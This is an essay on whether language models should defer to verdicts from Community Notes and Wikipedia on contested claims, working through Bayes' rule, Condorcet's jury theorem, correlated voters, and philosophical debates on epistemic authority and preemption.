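# Should Language Models Defer to Procedurally Produced Consensus on Contested Claims?

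## Procedural consensus, contested claims and degrees of deference

Procedural consensus is a conclusion on a disputed claim that a community reaches under published rules, whatever its individual members believe. Large groups of online volunteers reach such conclusions every day on the social network X and on Wikipedia. On X, contributors write and rate Community Notes, short texts that appear under misleading posts. On Wikipedia, editors argue over the wording of an article until one version holds. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes Wikipedia, and users ask them about many of the disputes that these volunteers have already argued over. A model can treat the resulting note or wording as evidence, give it as the answer or set it aside. The right choice depends on the kind of claim and on what the procedure measures.

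### The two procedures

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot in the United States when X was still Twitter, and has run worldwide since December 2022. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which has since spread to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. A contributor attaches a note to a post, and other contributors, who at first are the only people who can see the note, rate its helpfulness. An algorithm then uses those ratings to select the notes that every user will see. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the platform selected notes by majority rule until March 2022. Since then it has used a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Meta's *Community Notes* page illustrates the idea with three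 sports fans, two of whom have always rated notes alike while the third rated them the opposite way. When all three approve a new note, the third fan's approval is the informative one. X states that its own staff cannot edit notes, and a note does not by itself lead the company to remove a post. Some notes are published and later disappear, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) documents.

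Wikipedia editors have no such formula. An edit stands until somebody objects, and editors then discuss it on the article's talk page. If they get stuck, they can open a request for comment (RfC), a formal invitation to other editors to join the discussion, which an uninvolved editor often closes by stating the outcome. Wikipedia's consensus policy requires neither unanimity nor a vote. The quality of an argument under the site's rules matters more than the number of people who support it, and "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing. No higher body rules on content. Administrators can block editors for misconduct, and the Arbitration Committee, the last resort for intractable disputes, does not decide what an article should contain. When a discussion ends without agreement, the older text commonly stays, so a sentence that looks settled may remain only because editors could not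 agree on changing it. Any editor may reopen the matter with a new argument.

Raters of notes on X judge whether a note is helpful, and Wikipedia editors judge what reliable publications support, so neither group votes on whether a claim is true. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) observes that notes usually supply missing context and avoid labels such as "false". Wikipedia's verifiability policy bars editors from adding a fact, however sure of it they are, until a reliable source has published it. Judging a claim true or false on the basis of either procedure's verdict therefore requires a further inference. The absence of a verdict supports even less. A post without a note has not necessarily passed any check, because X's algorithm cannot select a note until raters on both sides have looked at it, and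 *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that there may never be enough raters in a small language community.

### What kind of agreement this is

The word "consensus" only loosely describes these outcomes. In *End decision-making by consensus*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger complains that the community has turned the idea into its opposite. He and the early editors used the word to mean an article that presented rival views side by side, which people could agree on even if they disagreed about the facts.

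His complaint does not rule out a weaker sense of "consensus". Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, separates a consensus of belief from a consensus of acceptance. To accept something is to adopt a policy of treating it as true in a given context, so people can accept a claim they doubt. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further. On her view, which Andersen (2017) sets out, a group can hold a belief that few or even none of its members hold personally, provided they have shown that they are willing to let it stand as the group's. An editor who still thinks an article is wrong but drops her objection after an RfC has shown this willingness. This kind of consensus is harder to use as evidence. Beatty (2018), in *Consensus*, points out that consensus in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) means that nobody openly objects, which does not show how far the members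 agree.

Beatty's example also shows how easily procedural consensus can be mistaken for scientific consensus. Hawks's *consilience convergence and consensus* describes an editorial in which Holden Thorp, editor of the journal *Science*, complains that the public takes scientific consensus to be the result of a poll. Thorp understands it as independent lines of evidence converging on one conclusion. Scientific consensus in this sense is a fact about the evidence, whereas an IPCC report is a document that a committee has agreed to let stand. The report's value to a reader lies in how faithfully it conveys the scientific consensus.

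An opinion poll measures what the people in a sample believe at the time, with every answer counting equally and no exchange of reasons. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports that 93.2% of the 6,807 scientists who responded to a survey led by Vickers, a philosopher, agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. Critics object that science is about truth, not majority opinion. Harald Wiltsche, who coordinates the work at Linköping University (2025), replies that this misses the point of the study. He is right about the measurement, because a survey can show how widely scientists hold a view without showing why they hold it.

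A court judgment is perhaps the closest analogue to a Wikipedia verdict. A judge or jury decides whether the admissible evidence meets a standard of proof, and an acquittal does not establish that the defendant is innocent. Wikipedia editors also have rules about what they may consider, and they too can follow every rule and reach a false conclusion. Unlike a Wikipedia verdict, a judgment binds the parties and becomes final once appeals run out.

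Finally, a prediction market produces a probability estimate. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents means that traders collectively put the chance at roughly 70%. A published note or a Wikipedia sentence doesn't come with a probability, so a model that uses one has to estimate its reliability from other information. Markets also need someone to declare the result, and nobody can do that for many of the most bitterly contested claims.

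### Four kinds of contested claim

Here, a claim is contested if a substantial number of informed people dispute it, whether over facts, definitions or values. Requiring that they be informed excludes disputes about the shape of the Earth. Contested claims fall into four kinds, and a verdict means something different for each.

Claims about checkable events are the simplest kind. For example, a photograph circulates as a picture of this week's flood, and somebody finds it in a 2019 news report. The verdict on such a claim is either right or wrong, and anyone with the link to the report can check it.

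An unsettled scientific question also has a true answer, but nobody can look it up yet. For example, researchers who know the same studies disagree about whether social media has caused the rise in depression among teenagers. A good verdict on such a question conveys the state of the evidence, and sometimes the only correct verdict is that the question is open.

Other disputes are about a classification that depends on a definition. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, criticised the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was carrying out a genocide. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts that Wales proposed a sentence reporting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had variously described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected the description. Editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence were angry,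 and one of them told Wales to "show your homework". The legal definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. More facts narrow such a dispute but may not end it, because two people can agree on every death and every order and still disagree about whether the record proves that intent, or whether an encyclopedia should use the legal definition.

The remaining kind of contested claim is the value judgment, such as the claim that the death penalty is unjust. A community can settle how to describe the debate. If it settled the question itself, it would have made a decision, and it is hard to say what would make that decision accurate.

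Real posts mix these kinds of claims. Someone who calls a tax cut "a giveaway to the rich" is making a claim about sums of money, choosing a definition of "rich" and complaining about fairness. A note that corrects the sums doesn't address the definition or the complaint.

### Belief, assertion and attribution

Whether a model should defer is a question about what it believes, what it asserts and what it attributes to others. A model's belief here means the probability it gives to a claim, which researchers estimate from its answers to many versions of a question or from its internal workings. An assertion is something the model tells the user in its own voice, such as "This photograph dates from 2019." An attribution reports what somebody else holds, such as "A Community Note dates this photograph to 2019." The attribution is true even if the note is mistaken.

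Wales proposed that the Gaza article attribute the contested claim instead of asserting it, and under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should attribute claims whenever reliable sources disagree. Editors avoid attribution for plain facts because a sentence such as "astronomers believe that the Earth orbits the Sun" suggests a dispute that doesn't exist. A model that attributed everything would never be caught in an error, but it would often be useless to someone who wanted to know whether a photograph was real.

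Someone who defers to a claim may also assert it without believing it. Moore and Beatty (2012), in *Political Authority and Scientific Authority*, argue that deference to scientists is better understood as accepting their statements than as believing them. This is familiar for people, since a civil servant can work from an official forecast she privately doubts. It is more awkward for a model, because most users take an unqualified answer as a report of what the model's evidence supports.

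How confident that answer should sound depends on calibration, meaning that a model's confidence should match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 800 of every thousand claims to which it gives 80% are true. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If it gave 50% to every claim in a set where half were true, it would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Calibration still limits deference. If nine in ten notes of some kind prove correct, a model that repeats them all with 99% confidence is overconfident, even though it is usually right. Calibration can be tested only on claims that are eventually settled as true or false. Value judgments, and classifications whose definition is itself in dispute, are not settled this way, so "80% confident" loses its ordinary meaning when applied to them.

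### Four degrees of deference

Deference means giving a source's verdict more weight than the reasons one can check for oneself would justify. It comes in degrees, which the flood photograph can illustrate. Suppose a model, before seeing any note, puts the chance that the picture is from this week at 70%. A published note then dates the picture to 2019 but includes no link the model can open.

A model that ignores the verdict stays at 70%. A model that weighs it as evidence adjusts its estimate according to how reliable such notes are. If they appear four times as often under false claims as under true ones, the 70% falls to about 37%. A model that adopts the verdict unless there is strong contrary evidence answers "2019" and leaves its own estimate out of the answer, but it would answer differently if, for example, the photographer's original file carried this week's date. A model that always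 adopts the verdict would answer "2019" even if it had that file. Philosophers call deference "preemption" when the verdict replaces one's own reasons instead of being added to them, and always adopting the verdict is preemption without exceptions.

In practice, the large difference is between weighing a verdict and adopting it by default. At 37%, an honest model that weighs the verdict would tell the user that the picture is probably old but that it is not sure, while a model that adopts the verdict by default would just give the year. Its answer then depends on what counts as strong contrary evidence, and in particular on whether its own reasoning can ever qualify or only a document that the user could also inspect.

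### Why the question is pressing for models

A mistaken rule of deference does more damage in a widely used model than in one person, who may mislead only herself and perhaps a few friends, because the model repeats the error to many thousands of people. Users now routinely ask chatbots whether a post they have just read is true. Models have also already absorbed some of the verdicts. *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025) treats Wikipedia as infrastructure that shapes what AI models learn, and Wilmot describes chatbots that increasingly repeat its content. AI systems also contribute to the notes themselves. Lloyd and colleagues report that by late 2025 X was letting users run AI systems that write them. When a model agrees with a note, both may therefore derive from the same source.

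The best argument for deference starts with the model's limited access to evidence. A model usually cannot telephone a witness or visit an archive, but contributors can, and the rules require their findings to get past people inclined to object. Outsiders can also inspect the process, since X publishes its code and ratings and Wikipedia keeps its talk pages open. Hardly anyone outside a company can trace how its training choices shaped a model's view of a political dispute, so a model that overrules the public procedure replaces a judgment outsiders can inspect with one they mostly cannot. Lone dissenters also have a poor record. Miller remarks in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that for every Galileo there are hundreds of misguided contrarians whom history has forgotten.

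The case against deference begins with the fact that agreement does not make a claim true. Miller also recalls that Indiana's House of Representatives passed a bill redefining pi by majority vote in 1897. Augenstein and colleagues worry that community moderation favours popularity over truth and treats facts as negotiable. The mathematical results that favour majorities assume that members judge independently and do better than chance, and Miller points out that it is unclear when real groups meet those conditions. A model that always adopted verdicts would sometimes have to assert what its own evidence showed to be false, and anyone who captured the procedure would also control the model's answers. Wikipedia's editors do not trust their own articles in this way, since their verifiability policy forbids citing one Wikipedia article as a source for another. The policy sends editors to the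 publications behind the article, which a model with a search tool can often consult too.

These objections are strong against always adopting a procedure's verdicts but much weaker against giving them some weight, because a procedure that aims at helpfulness or fidelity to sources may still be right far more often than not. For checkable events, researchers can find out how often it is right by comparing its verdicts with what turned out to be true. There is no such record for value judgments, so a model can learn from a verdict only what a community settled on.

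## How much a verdict should change a belief

A verdict of "false" from a procedure with an excellent record can justify near-certainty that one post is false and still leave another more likely true than not, if there was much stronger reason to believe the second post beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the probability a claim had before the verdict with the strength of the verdict.

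### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and a probability of 80% to odds of 4. When a verdict against the claim arrives, the odds change as follows:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

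The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a verdict if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. If the ratio is 1, the verdict is not evidence, because it was equally likely whether the claim was true or false. With a ratio of 4, the estimate for the flood photograph fell from 70% to 37%.

In an invented example with a stronger verdict, volunteers on a platform publish a corrective note under 8% of false posts and 0.2% of true ones, so a false post is 40 times as likely to get a note. Someone who thought a post as likely false as true would move from odds of 1 (50%) to odds of 40 (about 98%) that it is false after seeing a note. The volunteers miss 92% of false posts, but that hardly weakens the notes they do publish, because the strength of a note comes from how rarely true posts get one. It does mean that the absence of a note would lower the 50% only to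 48%.

The answer moves a good deal with the starting point:

| Suspicion before the note | Odds before | Odds after | Suspicion after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 98% |
| 80% | 4 | 160 | 99.4% |

Counting posts explains the surprising result in the top row. If 1% of 10,000 posts are false, eight of the 100 false posts get a note, and so do about 20 of the 9,900 true ones. A reader who sees one of these notes is therefore more likely to be looking at a true post than a false one, even though the volunteers are just as good as in the other rows.

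The ratio is easy to misjudge for two reasons. First, it depends heavily on the rate of notes under true posts, which is very small. If that rate were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the ratio would halve to 20 and the 29% would fall to 17%, yet a researcher would have to check a great many true posts to detect a difference of two in every thousand. Second, the ratio varies with the kind of claim. Suppose that on one bitter political dispute the same volunteers put notes under 2% of false posts and 0.5% of true ones. The ratio there is 4, which raises a 50% suspicion only to 80%. A model that used the platform-wide 40 would be badly overconfident on that dispute.

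The ratios of several verdicts on the same claim can be multiplied together only if the verdicts are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Two such notes with a ratio of 40 each would then give 1,600. If the second group of volunteers copied the first, its note has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. According to Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman held that another expert's agreement carries weight only to the extent that she would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. The agreement of a guru's obedient followers therefore adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

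### Condorcet's jury theorem

A single verdict combines many people's judgements, so the same problem arises within it. The classic result on combining such judgements is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the assumptions. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the voters' chances of being right are statistically independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

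The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so the more votes there are, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time. With 101 voters, about 61 are right on average, and that number typically varies by about five either way. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, which is about twice the typical variation below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time.

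Real voters make some of their mistakes together. Let r be the correlation between one voter's being right and another's, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the two are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the share of correct votes swing more widely from question to question. Its variance, the usual measure of such swings, is 1+(n-1)r times what it would be for n independent voters. The group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

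n / (1 + (n-1)r)

With n = 101 and r = 0.1, the effective number of independent voters is 101/11, or about nine. A majority of nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 73% of the time, so a correlation that most people would call weak removes most of the benefit of having a crowd. Recruiting more people doesn't restore it, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows, so a million voters with this correlation count as about ten.

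The 73% is an approximation, and the average correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose that on nine questions in ten the voters judge independently, and on the tenth they all copy one randomly chosen member. The correlation between any two of them is again 0.1, but the majority is right about 94% of the time. Errors that coincide completely on a few questions do less harm overall than errors that coincide a little on all of them. Someone who sees only one verdict usually can't tell which pattern produced it.

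If voters are each right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group is less likely to be right. With 101 independent voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Correlation between votes makes the majority less likely to be wrong in this case. If the 101 voters are equivalent to nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

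Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who learned that she was usually wrong could reverse all her judgements. But she can learn this only from questions whose answers eventually come out. People who are reliable in general can also be unreliable on a particular question when the evidence they share is misleading. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. Jurors who attend closely to the footage will convict him, and adding more attentive jurors will not change the verdict.

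Their version of the theorem allows for such cases. It requires only that voters be competent more often than they are incompetent to the same degree, and it no longer implies that a huge group is almost certain to be right. Suppose that each voter is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the evidence misleads. Averaged over all questions, each voter is right 60% of the time, as before. The majority of a large group will be right on nearly all of the easy questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so as the group grows, its accuracy approaches 75%, the share of questions on which the evidence doesn't mislead.

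### Shared sources, self-selection and discussion

Neither Community Notes nor Wikipedia takes a simple majority vote, so one can't use Condorcet's theorem to calculate the probability that a verdict is correct from the number of raters or editors. Independence between participants still matters, as it does in the theorem, but these procedures lack it in several ways.

Votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because no voter influences another, since anything that affects several voters at once will correlate their answers. Shared evidence is the obvious example. Everyone who rates a note on X reads the same text and can follow the same link. Wikipedia editors may find five newspapers that report an event and not notice that all five reprinted one news agency's story. Shared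 concepts and methods also correlate votes, as does a hot, noisy jury room.

Influence from an opinion leader can be just as damaging. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. If p is the voters' own chance of being right, a huge crowd can correct the leader's mistakes if the probability of copying is below 1 - 1/(2p). For voters who are right 60% of the time, that limit is one in six. Above it, fewer than half of the votes are likely to be right when the leader is wrong, so the crowd becomes no more reliable than the leader.

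Volunteers also choose which disputes to enter, and their opinions may affect that choice. In another invented case, 60% of the informed people who might join a discussion have the right answer, but those with the wrong answer care more and are twice as likely to turn up. Only 43% of the participants are then right (0.6 divided by 1.4). The majority of 101 such participants is right about 7% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 people drawn at random from the whole informed group. This can happen even if every participant judges sincerely and alone, which is one reason an outsider can learn so little from the number of participants.

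Discussion among participants is harder to assess. It gives them common information, which makes their errors more alike and so seems to be a drawback, but it may also make each of them more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each judgement as depending on certain sources, and deliberation as sharing those sources. Discussion can therefore help a group whose members know different things much more than one whose members have all read the same article.

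In the approximation above, whether discussion makes a majority more accurate depends on how independent its members were beforehand. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, their majority is right about 73% of the time. If discussion then raises individual accuracy to 75% and the correlation to 0.3, the majority is right about 84% of the time, even though the group now counts as only about three independent people. If the 101 had been fully independent before the discussion, it would have lowered the majority's accuracy from 98% to about 84%. Discussion reduces independence less in groups that already share most of their influences, which surely includes most online communities.

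The evidence from real groups is mixed. Miller reports that Jürgen Habermas cites psychological studies in which critical public discussion converges on the truth, while Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite others in which it drives groups towards extreme positions. Sunstein and Solomon would prefer to collect judgements that people have formed separately. Whether discussion helps probably depends on the kind of question. If one participant has found the flood photograph in a 2019 news report, she can post the link and the others can check it in a minute. A poll taken beforehand would have given her answer no more weight than each of 100 guesses. When no participant can produce such conclusive evidence, confident and persistent people are more likely to win the discussion.

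### When agreement indicates knowledge

Miller argues that an outsider who can't judge a subject herself should take agreement as support for a claim when shared knowledge best explains the agreement. He lists the rival explanations. The group may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. Misleading evidence or a common bias may have led everyone to the same mistake. Or the members may have had other reasons to appear united, as leading American geneticists did in a 1956 report on atomic radiation. They disagreed considerably about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

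Miller proposes three conditions that together make these rival explanations unlikely. The parties must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms, which he calls social calibration. Their agreement must rest on varied lines of evidence that all appear to support the same conclusion. The parties must also be socially diverse in ways that matter to the question. All three conditions are matters of degree. A consensus document from the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo may not have met the first condition. On one account, delegates could sign it because they read phrases such as "reproductive rights" differently.

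He argues for diversity with a thought experiment. In it, epidemiological and chemical studies of several kinds all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and scientists agree that it doesn't. We then learn that tobacco companies helped to fund every study. The funding now explains the studies' agreement at least as well as the truth of their conclusion would. In terms of Bayes' rule, such agreement is now more probable if the conclusion is false, so the likelihood ratio has fallen towards 1.

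Aviezer Tucker had earlier proposed a purely social test. He asked whether the agreement was uncoerced and whether the group was large and too mixed for a common interest or bias to explain the result. Miller objects that different biases can lead different people to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when in most cases the cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. These causes had little to do with each other. The example gives good reason to doubt that a mixed crowd of volunteers will cancel out its own errors.

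Jacob Stegenga accepts that diversity, one of Miller's conditions, tends to accompany good assessment of evidence, but he denies that it is necessary, since stricter methods could restrain biased interpretation without it. One weakness of his proposal is that outsiders often can't readily tell whether a group applied strict methods well, while they can more easily find out who took part. Luca Gasparri objects that Miller and Tucker describe the signs of a trustworthy consensus but not how a community comes to trust its members and combine their beliefs. For Miller, a consensus that fails his test may still be correct and rest on good reasons, but the agreement itself adds nothing to those reasons.

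John Beatty and Alfred Moore's *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), discussed at length in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, starts from Gilbert's idea that members let a view stand as the group's. Beatty and Moore add that members should do so because of the quality of the deliberation. The group then has no reason to hide a minority that still disagrees. Outsiders can learn from the minority's presence that the winning view faced a serious rival, and from its consent that the losing side thought it had a proper hearing.

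*Explicating different ways of consensus making* objects that requiring the minority's consent asks too much, because minorities in real scientific disputes often go on arguing and do not concede that the process was fair. Sometimes no position has a majority. Losers can also feel well treated by a group that has reached the wrong answer, so their consent raises the likelihood ratio only if groups that listen well are more often right, which is plausible but needs to be shown. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) proposes that scientists who lack a consensus publish a minority report next to the majority's, because a majority report alone can conceal conflicting reasons and evidence. An outsider with both reports can weigh the reasons for herself, whether or not the minority accepts the result.

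Visible dissent may even make the majority view more credible. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that an overwhelming majority with a few dissenters is often better evidence for a scientific theory than complete agreement, because groupthink would tend to produce complete agreement. By groupthink he means that once a majority has formed, nearly everyone else adopts its view regardless of the evidence. If that happened, the number of later supporters is not further evidence for the theory.

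He makes this precise with the likelihood ratio, taken here in favour of the theory. Let g be the probability of groupthink and E the observed level of support:

ratio = [g × P(E | groupthink) + (1-g) × P(E | true, no groupthink)] ÷ [g × P(E | groupthink) + (1-g) × P(E | false, no groupthink)]

Groupthink produces agreement whether or not the theory is true, so the groupthink term is the same in the ratio's numerator and denominator. The larger that term is compared with the others, the closer the ratio is to 1. In Dellsén's illustration, a layperson already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept the theory. She gives groupthink a probability of 1%. Without it, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it about as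 much as acceptance by 86.

Suppose, for illustration, that groupthink leads to complete agreement 20% of the time and to exactly 95 supporters 5% of the time. If independent experts judged a true theory, exactly 95 would accept it about 18% of the time, but all 100 would accept it only about 0.6% of the time, because even good experts make mistakes. The ratio is then nearly 370 for 95 supporters but only about 4 for 100, which is why such a small suspicion of groupthink can matter so much.

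The result has limits, some of which Dellsén states. It doesn't apply where experts could hardly be wrong, as with the shape of the Earth. Nor does it favour narrow majorities, since in his example anything much below 86 is weaker evidence than unanimity. The dissent must also be a sign that people were free to think for themselves. Dellsén suggests that the few sceptical scientists promoted by opponents of climate policy should, if anything, strengthen a layperson's belief in human-caused warming. This inference seems hasty. If a lobby can always find or pay a handful of dissenters, they will appear whether or not everyone else is conforming, so their presence is little help in judging whether there is groupthink.

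A related argument may suit online procedures better. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that when experts disagree on some issues, outsiders have more reason to trust them where they agree, because people who disagree about most things are evidently not in the habit of copying one another. A bridging algorithm rewards roughly this kind of agreement by giving weight to approval from raters who usually disagree. The ulcer case still applies, though, because political opponents may rely on the same newspaper or textbook, or make the same mistake.

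### What one has to know about a procedure

The most useful figures are how often the procedure rules against false claims of the kind in question and how often it rules against true ones. These two rates make up the likelihood ratio. If researchers have measured both rates, nobody needs separate figures for the participants' individual accuracy or the correlation between participants, because the measured rates already include those effects.

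Without such measurements, one has to estimate the ratio from how the procedure works. That means finding out whether participants are right more than half the time on this kind of claim, how many separate sources lie behind their judgements, and whether their opinions influenced their decision to take part. The amount of visible dissent also helps, provided that dissenters have something to lose by speaking up. These estimates are rough, and a sensible reader would keep the ratio well below what the number of participants suggests.

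Bayes' rule also requires a starting probability. For a post picked more or less at random, this is the share of similar posts that are false. The starting probability must not already reflect the verdict. If a model assigns a higher probability that a post is false partly because its training data contained the note, or an article based on the note, then multiplying the odds by 40 would count the same evidence twice.

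Published accuracy figures often give the share of verdicts that turned out to be correct instead. Suppose that 90% of a platform's notes were right to call a post false. If half of the posts that volunteers looked at were false, the notes had a likelihood ratio of 9. If only a tenth were false, the ratio was 81, because the volunteers had to pick out the false posts from many more true ones. For a new post that a reader thinks is 10% likely to be false, a note with a ratio of 9 raises that probability to 50%, and a ratio of 81 raises it to 90%.

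## Weighing a verdict against replacing one's own judgement with it

Bayes' rule combines a verdict with everything else one knows. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the source is more reliable than oneself, because one's own poorer judgement then affects the answer. They favour preemption, in which the verdict replaces one's own reasons.

### The case for preemption

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised the central argument for political authority, which Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose someone can identify a range of cases in which an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does. She makes up her own mind first and, where she and the authority disagree, gives some extra weight to its answer. Her error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where that weight reverses her judgement, but stays as high as before in the others. She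 can therefore match the authority's record only by following it in all these cases.

Linda Zagzebski extended the argument to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, treating someone as an authority is justified by a conscientious judgement that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out alone. We still remember our own reasons but stop counting them, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against her hurry. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority. A community's procedure could presumably be one too.

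To illustrate the argument, suppose a community is right about 90% of a set of claims and a model is right about 70%, their errors are independent, and half the claims are true. Out of 1,000 claims, the two disagree on 340, and the community is right on 270 of those. A model that always follows the community gets 900 right. If it instead keeps its own answer in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements, it gets 850 right.

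Preemption also protects against bias. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's observation that someone who worries that her moral judgement is biased has no guarantee that deliberating further will be any better. A model whose training has slanted its view of a political dispute has the same problem, because the slant would also affect how it weighs the verdict.

### The total-evidence reply

Lackey holds that an expert's word is always one piece of evidence among others. In the invented case, a model that weighed the verdict correctly would get the same 900 right as one that replaced its own judgement with it. The community's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the model's own judgement a ratio of 7/3, so when they disagree the odds favour the community by 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%, and the model would always side with the community. It would also be about 95% confident when the two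 agreed and 79% when they didn't, whereas a model that discarded its own judgement would be 90% confident in both cases. Raz's argument therefore counts against giving a reliable verdict too little weight, but not against weighing it.

His argument also assumes that no other relevant information is available. Suppose that for 100 of the 1,000 claims the model can open a document the volunteers never saw, such as the original file of the flood photograph. The volunteers are right on 60 of these 100 claims and on 840 of the other 900, which makes 900 in total. If the documents lead the model to the right answer on 99 of the 100 claims, and it follows the volunteers on the rest, it gets 939 right.

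Such exceptions help only if the model is good at recognising them. If it were right on just half of the 100 claims where it judged its evidence decisive, its total would fall to 890. To justify the exceptions, the model must beat the volunteers' 60% accuracy on those claims, not their 90% average.

Zagzebski accepts that an authority can lose its standing. If a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient trusts the physician's expertise less than her own belief that the dose is too high. Lackey replies that the prescription seems outrageous only because of other things the patient knows, which preemption was supposed to exclude. This reply seems right, and it leaves little difference between weighing and preemption with sensible exceptions.

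Discarding reasons has drawbacks even when the verdict is correct. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't base it on them loses some of her justification. Lackey adds that someone who has stopped collecting evidence will have little to fall back on if she later loses faith in the authority. A model that had learned only a procedure's verdicts would also have little to fall back on if someone took control of the procedure.

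### Treating a source as an expert function

Deference can also be stated in terms of probabilities. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007), to treat an advisor as an expert is to adopt whatever probability she has:

P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

Here H is any claim in her field. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so does the person who defers to her. This is reasonable only if she has all the relevant information that he has. In Elga's example he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he can still rely on her judgement by asking what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

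P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the extra information. If she would put the chance of rain after seeding at 50%, he should too.

The second formula suits a model that has found a document the volunteers missed. The model's answer should depend on what the volunteers would have concluded if they had seen it. On Wikipedia, somebody can find this out by posting the document on the talk page, but a model that must answer a user within seconds can only estimate it. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely appropriate anyway, because nobody can be certain of having picked a good advisor, and some forecasts, such as a confident prediction that it will rain eggplants, are too absurd to follow.

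In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They allow deference to be local, so one can defer to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, a model could defer to volunteers on every decision that depends on when a photograph was taken, but not on what "rich" means in an argument about tax.

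*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that plausible versions of two rules for using a pair of sources together conflict with the laws of probability. The first rule is to adopt either source's probability when only that one is known, and the second is to take a weighted average when both are known and differ. A model that consults both Community Notes and Wikipedia therefore can't simply average them, and needs to consider how their errors are related.

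### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Someone who hasn't measured a source's accuracy still needs grounds for trusting it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. He had individual experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence apply to a community better than others.

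Novices can seldom check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks a novice may notice when one side rebuts every argument and the other has no answer. Communities make this fairly easy, since a note may link to its source and Wikipedia's talk pages record which objections received a reply. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies may only show practice in debate. An editor may also get the last word on a talk page just by having more free time than the others.

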